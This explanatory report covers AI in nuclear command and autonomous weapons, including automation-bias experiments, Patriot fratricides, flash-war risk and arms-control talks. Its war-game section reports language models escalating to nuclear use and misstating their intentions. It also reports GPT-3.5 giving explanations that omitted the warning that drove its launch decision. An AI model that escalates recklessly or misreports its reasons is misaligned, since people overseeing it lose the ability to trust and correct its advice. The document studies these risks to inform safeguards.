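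An opponent may also react to AI before anyone has relied on it in a crisis. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, considers whether future AI could make submarines in the ocean detectable. A country that thought its submarines were no longer hidden would have more reason to fear a first strike and to fire early, even if the other side used AI only to gather intelligence.

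Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that a leader can make a nuclear threat more believable by handing the launch decision to a machine in advance. They tested this on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 citizens. In their scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that people would decide whether to strike, and others that an automated system would launch the strike when it detected intervention.

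Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports that the automated threat made citizens over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and members of parliament about 9 per cent more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence. The effect was modest, and most participants did not change their position. But a government would not need to build the system to benefit, because a convincing bluff might work just as well.

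### Do people trust the machine too much?

Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, reports the experiment closest to the warning problem. Tao gave 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the risk and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI trained on military data, but Tao had written the assessments to suit the experiment.

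After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. For one group the AI had been reliable every time, and for another it had made one glaring mistake. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI gave a 67 per cent chance of attack and recommended a first strike.

| Group | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
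| AI reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI badly wrong in one earlier crisis | 9.1% |

These percentages fit 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44, so a few different decisions would have changed the result noticeably. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant expertise. No group had a human adviser, so some people may have followed confident advice whatever its source. Still, the last row suggests that letting operators see the system fail during training would be a simple precaution.

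In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, right or wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Kahn and her co-authors compared the cadets with 702 young people with some university education, drawn from a 2022 survey of nine countries.

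The civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of the trials where they could have checked it by eye. The cadets were less than half as likely to, according to Defense One (2026). Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them.

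Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better judgement. The cadets' greater skill at the task is another possible explanation. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. An officer facing an unfamiliar pattern of warnings in a crisis might be in a position more like the civilians' than the cadets'.

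Some soldiers trust AI too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, which appears in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier 2026), reports strong distrust of the algorithm, especially when a strike would do great harm to civilians. Explaining the algorithm's recommendations reduced the distrust. Such distrust is the opposite of automation bias and can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct data from the ship's combat system.

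These results are compatible if trust depends on the task and on experience with the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when doing so took extra effort or when they already viewed AI favourably. Earlier research found more automation bias with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. A warning program that was right for ten years would therefore leave its operators badly prepared for its first serious error. The NORAD crews of 1980 had the opposite experience, because almost every warning they handled was harmless.

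None of these experiments included a president or serving warning officers. In a real crisis, the stakes might make them more careful, but stress and lack of time might make them rely more on the machine.

### Language models at war

Researchers have also studied the advice itself by having language models play war games. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

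In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) thought these results had caused too much alarm. They repeated part of the Rivera game with a small model that had little safety training. Each action had a score, from −2 for peaceful steps to 60 for nuclear ones. The average score fell by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33, when they lowered the setting that controls how random the model's answers were. It fell by 57 per cent, to 2.76, when they told the model to consider ways to calm the crisis, and the model then took no nuclear actions. They ran each version only ten times, but the result shows that a model's aggression depends partly on how people set it up.

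Newer models behaved aggressively in a more elaborate game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose in secret from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but could lie. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side that had made the choice knew.

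The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games, but this is not the rate of nuclear use. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme action and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war.

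GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear moves led the opponent to step back only 25 per cent of the time.

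Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, obtained much calmer answers. They put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varying the wording and the country each model was advising, and asked every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time and threatening to use them 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

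In Payne's study, models had to win a long contest against an opponent who might be lying, while Jensen and colleagues asked models for one recommendation at a time and always included "no escalation" among the options. A model that is cautious when it answers a single question may become much less cautious after 15 turns of a losing game.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy between the countries. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese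 instead of English.

Inconsistent answers are a practical problem for a command staff. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five, an officer who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one such recommendation. Someone who already favours a threat can keep asking until the model produces one. Reducing the model's randomness would make its answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini, the most consistent model on the escalation questions, also recommended nuclear use most often.

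### From the game to the command post

War games are weak evidence of how often AI advice would lead to war. The designers choose the goals, options and time limits, and no one dies if a model makes a mistake. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they could not tell whether the models were more warlike than officers would be. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers, often to combine diplomacy with pressure. A military version of a model would also have its own instructions and secret documents, and might behave differently from the public one.

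Most importantly, the models' choices in these games took effect without human review, whereas people in a command post would read the advice and could reject it. Payne did not test this arrangement, as Computer Weekly points out. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI advice may push leaders towards force by speeding up their decisions. A better test would give experienced officers the same crisis with and without AI advice, and make some of the advice wrong. The European Leadership Network (2026) came closer to this with a simulated nuclear crisis in which people, including military advisers, worked with uncertain reports and AI-assisted information.

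The games are more useful for finding faults in the tools. A model that changes its answer when someone repeats the question, or becomes far more aggressive under a deadline, has a weakness that would matter in any command post. A calm result is only partly reassuring, because it applies only to the situations and model versions that the researchers tested.

### What governments have promised

In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar promises that year. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call the agreement a valuable first step.

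The following month, a US defence law made it national policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the requirement that people act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The policy sets no penalties. A stricter 2023 bill, which would have banned spending on any system that let AI launch a nuclear weapon, did not pass.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which urged nuclear-armed countries to keep humans in control. The United States and Russia voted against it, although both have accepted the principle. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had promised human control in some form. The exceptions were Israel and North Korea.

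The American review's promise covers the information that reaches the president, while the statement with China mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could keep the promise in the statement with China and still let AI write the warning, rank the options and estimate the enemy's intentions. It could also let AI recommend alerts, which could start Bracken's spiral before either leader had decided to use a weapon.

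Other governments would also struggle to check whether a country was keeping its promise. Schelling had noticed that no inspector could see how much evidence a commander would demand before firing, and an officer's trust in a program is no easier to observe. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn the general principle into operational safeguards.

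### Human control over processed data

The NORAD alerts of June 1980 help show what those safeguards would have to do. Then, too, officers saw only processed data, which a faulty chip had changed.

| | June 1980 | A warning system using AI |
|---|---|---|
| What officers see | Numbers of missiles | Possibly a probability of attack, with reasons and recommended actions |
| What exposes a mistake | Numbers that jumped about and differed between command posts | Perhaps nothing, if every post receives the same believable assessment |
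| Independent evidence | Direct lines from satellites and some radars to SAC | Only data that reach officers without passing through the program |
| Freedom to wait | Great for retaliation, almost none for SAC's first precautions | Depends on the rules and on how much time remains |

Officers can stay in control without seeing raw data if they can find out that the display is wrong, have enough time to do so and are free to act on what they find. The duty controller at Strategic Air Command (SAC) in 1980 was a human in the loop, but his instructions gave him no choice about the first alert.

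AI could make mistakes harder to notice. A program that has misread its data may still produce a consistent, detailed and convincing account of an attack, and asking it to explain itself may not reveal the error. Tao also ran the experiment on two older language models. One of them, GPT-3.5, launched in nine of ten runs after the false AI warning. In five of those nine runs, its explanation gave other reasons and omitted the warning that had apparently changed its decision.

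A second AI would be a useful check only if it failed in different situations from the first. Two programs that learned from the same simulated attacks could share a blind spot even if they ran on separate computers. Tao recommends training them differently and not letting one use the other's conclusions, to avoid a cascading failure that looks to the operator like independent agreement.

Exercises could measure how much control people really have. Suppose one officer accepts 98 per cent of the system's correct warnings and 95 per cent of its false ones, while another accepts 95 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. Both are formally allowed to reject warnings, but only the second uses that authority to catch mistakes.

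The Joint Chiefs' 1980 rule, which required direct sensor data to confirm a computer's warning, could also apply to AI. The confirmation would have to come from sensor readings that the AI had not processed. Examining those readings would take officers some of the minutes that planners hoped to save.

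## Networked and autonomous weapons since 1991

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Eleven days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Patriot is a mobile system of radars, computers and launchers that defends against aircraft and missiles. Both times the system's computer had classified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile. When NORAD's displays showed false missiles in 1979 and 1980, officers could compare several sensors before anyone fired, but a Patriot crew could act on a false report within a minute of receiving it.

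### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The US Army built Patriot to shoot down aircraft, but since the 1991 Gulf War it had used the system mainly against ballistic missiles. In Iraq the batteries had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. One crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and the crew fired when no answer came.

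A British inquiry found that several protections had failed together. The table is based on its published summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

| Protection | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Classification by the computer | Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just Iraq's, and the descending Tornado met them |
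| Encrypted IFF | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not show |
| Unencrypted IFF | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Information from headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| Safe routes for aircraft | The planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
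| The crew's judgement | The crew had about one minute, and its training taught it to engage early and trust the system |

The inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously", which meant only that it lacked full contact with its headquarters. The crew launched the missile and broke no rules. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

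US Central Command blamed the failed IFF equipment and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation is more useful, because equipment on aircraft often fails and the other protections should have allowed for that, even though an IFF reply from the Tornado would have prevented the attack.

Better links would not have been enough to prevent the attack on the F/A-18 near Karbala. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the battery that misidentified the jet did notify its air-defence headquarters, which also marked the jet's path as a missile track. The analyst Paul Scharre adds in *Army of None* (2018) that this Patriot was in automatic firing mode. Officers told the crew to ready the launchers but did not order it to fire, and the computer fired them once they were ready.

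The Army already knew from a series of tests that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley 2007), an Army study of how people worked with the system. Engineers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not include the warnings. As the Army automated more of Patriot over 25 years, the operators' job changed from controlling the equipment to supervising it, but they still trained mostly by repeating fixed drills. The Army also often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley attributes the crews' automation bias to these decisions more than to the crews themselves.

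### Why a small error rate was too high

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war, and two of them (18 per cent) were friendly aircraft. But the units mistakenly attacked only about one in every 20,000 coalition flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), whose task force on Patriot included the SAGE designer Robert Everett, counted about 41,000 such flights.

The percentage was high because Iraq fired few missiles at the areas Patriot was defending. If Iraq had fired 500 and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been 0.4 per cent of its engagements. The board concluded that a largely automatic system suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control.

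Automation had clear benefits too. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened their areas, almost certainly hit every one, and prevented any damage or deaths from them. Giving an operator much longer to decide may keep an aircraft from being shot down by mistake, but in a different war the same delay may lead to the loss of a base.

### Linking every sensor to every weapon

The Defense Science Board also found that commanders tended to assume their air-defence systems shared data, although the links were "simply not there". The Pentagon has since tried to connect sensors and weapons across all the services, under the name Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. For example, one service's drone might find a target, software might match it with the best-placed weapon of any service, and an officer might then approve the attack. In Kuwait, a network like this could have shown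 the Patriot crew that the "missile" had been flying with a group of coalition aircraft.

The difficulty is partly the same as with WWMCCS, because each service still buys equipment for its own missions. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems, who can enforce common technical standards on drones and swarm-coordination software, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs*. The officials in charge of WWMCCS in the 1960s lacked these powers.

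Faster links also leave less time for human judgement. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person initiates them now. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, which is compatible with the doctrine because the relevant chapter is about the future.

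Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to speed up the use of drones and robots across the services. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes his view that Ukraine succeeded less because of any one type of drone than because it could adapt quickly. Hegseth wants operators and engineers to work together and change designs as they learn. This is a faster version of the "evolutionary" approach that the Joint Chiefs once took to the WWMCCS network, and it requires a willingness to stop when a test goes badly, which their approach lacked.

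Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice to lead the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working by 1 October (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command's approved mission is mainly to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems.

Vincent writes that the command needs authorisation from Congress. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues instead that the president can create it under existing law and that only its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Support in Congress looked weak in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

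### When one machine's fault spreads to others

Common standards make it easier for weapons to work together, but common software can cause many of them to fail at once. If thousands of drones run the same program, a faulty update may affect them all, and an enemy trick that works on one may work on the others.

According to NDTV, the Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it was building a network of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to get information to commanders faster. Engineers would have to test these agents together as well as separately, because an agent that works well alone may still act on a wrong answer from another.

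### Flash war

Faults may also pass between opposing forces. Scharre and others have warned of a "flash war", in which automated weapons on two sides react to each other and escalate a fight before people can intervene. Bracken had described a similar spiral between nuclear forces on alert, though one in which people still ordered most of the steps.

Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with armed drone boats. A software fault makes one boat fire on a boat from the other navy. The boat it hits returns fire and reports an attack, and every nearby boat on its side automatically switches from patrolling to fighting. The first navy's boats detect this and do the same. When an officer reads the first report 30 seconds later, dozens of boats are already fighting.

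Fighting escalates when each reply is stronger than the attack it answers, and faster replies leave less time to stop it. If each side answers every attack with 20 per cent more force than it received, the attacks are more than ten times as large after 13 replies. The two governments have almost two weeks to stop the fighting at one reply a day, but only 26 seconds at one every two seconds. If each side instead answers with 20 per cent less force, the fighting dies out at any speed, and all the attacks together add up to only five times the first.

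No flash war has happened. The usual comparison is with the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent during the day and recovered much of the loss within minutes. The two US market regulators explained the crash that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

In their account, a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 stock futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about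 200 more than they sold.

The exchange's computer then automatically stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise. The prices of individual shares were still swinging wildly, and a few shares sold for a cent or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Some researchers think the regulators put too much blame on the fund. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with misleading other traders that day by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. In both accounts, the crash involved programs reacting to each other in ways their owners had not intended.

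### Where the comparison fails

The crash is good evidence that separate programs can create a dangerous loop even if each follows its instructions, but much weaker evidence about how a war would develop.

| | Stock market, 2010 | Opposing armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop everyone | The exchange | Nobody |
| Cost of stopping | Small, because all traders stop together | Possibly high, because the side that stops first may be vulnerable |
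| Common rules | Regulators can impose and enforce them | Rivals have to agree, and may cheat |
| Correcting mistakes | Exchanges can cancel trades | Nobody can undo deaths |
| Time per step | Thousandths of a second | Often minutes, because weapons have to travel |

The first four rows suggest that a flash war would be harder to stop than a market crash, because rival armed forces have no authority above them that can order a pause. Within weeks of the 2010 crash, American regulators required trading pauses for individual shares, and every trader had to accept them.

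The factor in the last row makes a flash war less likely. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs eight minutes to travel 20 kilometres, and a boat that has fired its missiles has to reload. Machine-speed escalation is therefore more plausible between forces that are already close together, or in cyberattacks and jamming, than between whole countries. Governments would also have to make decisions before a local fight became a large war, though a government that had just lost 50 boats might make them in a hurry.

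*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Wong and colleagues, describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Like the language-model games, this game shows a possible path to war but not how likely that path is.

### Ways to slow the exchange

Requiring a person to authorise each attack would slow every step. How much the delay helps depends on what the person can find out in that time, as the crew that shot down the Tornado also decided for itself to fire. Human authorisation also requires a working link to the weapon. In Ukraine, jamming has disrupted remotely piloted drones, which is one of the main military arguments for letting drones finish an attack by themselves.

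A weapon that loses its link could return home, much as SAC's bombers turned back unless they received an order. The enemy could then defeat it just by jamming the link. If the weapon continues its attack instead, nobody can call it back. At the very least, a dead link must not count as an order, the way noise on BOMARC's telephone lines once did.

Another approach is to authorise the weapon in advance but limit where, for how long and against what it may be used. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended such limits. A small area keeps a local exchange from drawing in distant forces, and a short search time reduces the number of mistaken attacks. Suppose an autonomous drone attacks a wrong target once in every 1,000 hours of searching. If 500 drones each search for half an hour, they will make about one mistake in every four operations, compared with about 12 mistakes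 per operation if each searches for a whole day. These figures assume that the drones make mistakes independently, but a fault in their shared software could make them all attack wrong targets in the first minute.

Rivals can also agree in advance on how to behave and how to explain an accident. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent incidents at sea, which set rules and signals for warships operating near each other. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). A telephone call could not stop a fight that lasts 26 seconds, but one government could call to explain that the fight had started by mistake, before the other decided whether to send more forces.

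### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Under the directive, a guided missile aimed at a target a person has chosen is semi-autonomous.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review some types of autonomous weapon twice, before development and before use. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a War on the Rocks article by a former official whose office rewrote the directive, explains that, contrary to common belief, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the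 loop" for each attack.

The directive exempts some operator-supervised defensive weapons from these extra reviews, including systems that protect bases against attacks too fast or too heavy for people to handle. Much of Patriot's work fits that description. The exemption makes military sense, but operators were supervising Patriot during the 2003 accidents, so supervision alone is not a strong safeguard.

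On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive to account for advances in AI. *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that his memo called for faster adoption of AI but also for systems that respect the chain of command. The following month, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the definitions because people still disagree about which weapons count as autonomous.

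### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014. The talks work by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others accept. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that more than 120 countries support negotiating a treaty, and names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main countries that have repeatedly blocked it.

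The UN General Assembly votes by majority, but it cannot bind governments to a treaty. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. The resolution, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), lists miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the risks.

On 21 November 2026 the Geneva meeting agreed to start developing international rules, with two years to draw up a text. It left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted to begin formal negotiations.

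The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Activists accused Russia, the United States and other military powers of blocking stronger language. The agreement commits governments to work on a text, which 12 years of meetings had not achieved, but the countries that most need restraining can still block or weaken that text.

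American and Russian negotiators had already weakened the draft, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post article. They removed requirements that a person verify targets chosen by AI before a strike and that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably".

A predictability rule might have prevented some accidents like those of 2003 by forcing armies to find out how a weapon behaves among thousands of friendly aircraft. It would do less to prevent a flash war. The fund's selling program in 2010 was predictable by itself, but the trouble came from how other traders' programs responded to it. To test for such loops before a war, rivals would have to tell each other how their weapons react to an attack, which armed forces normally keep secret.
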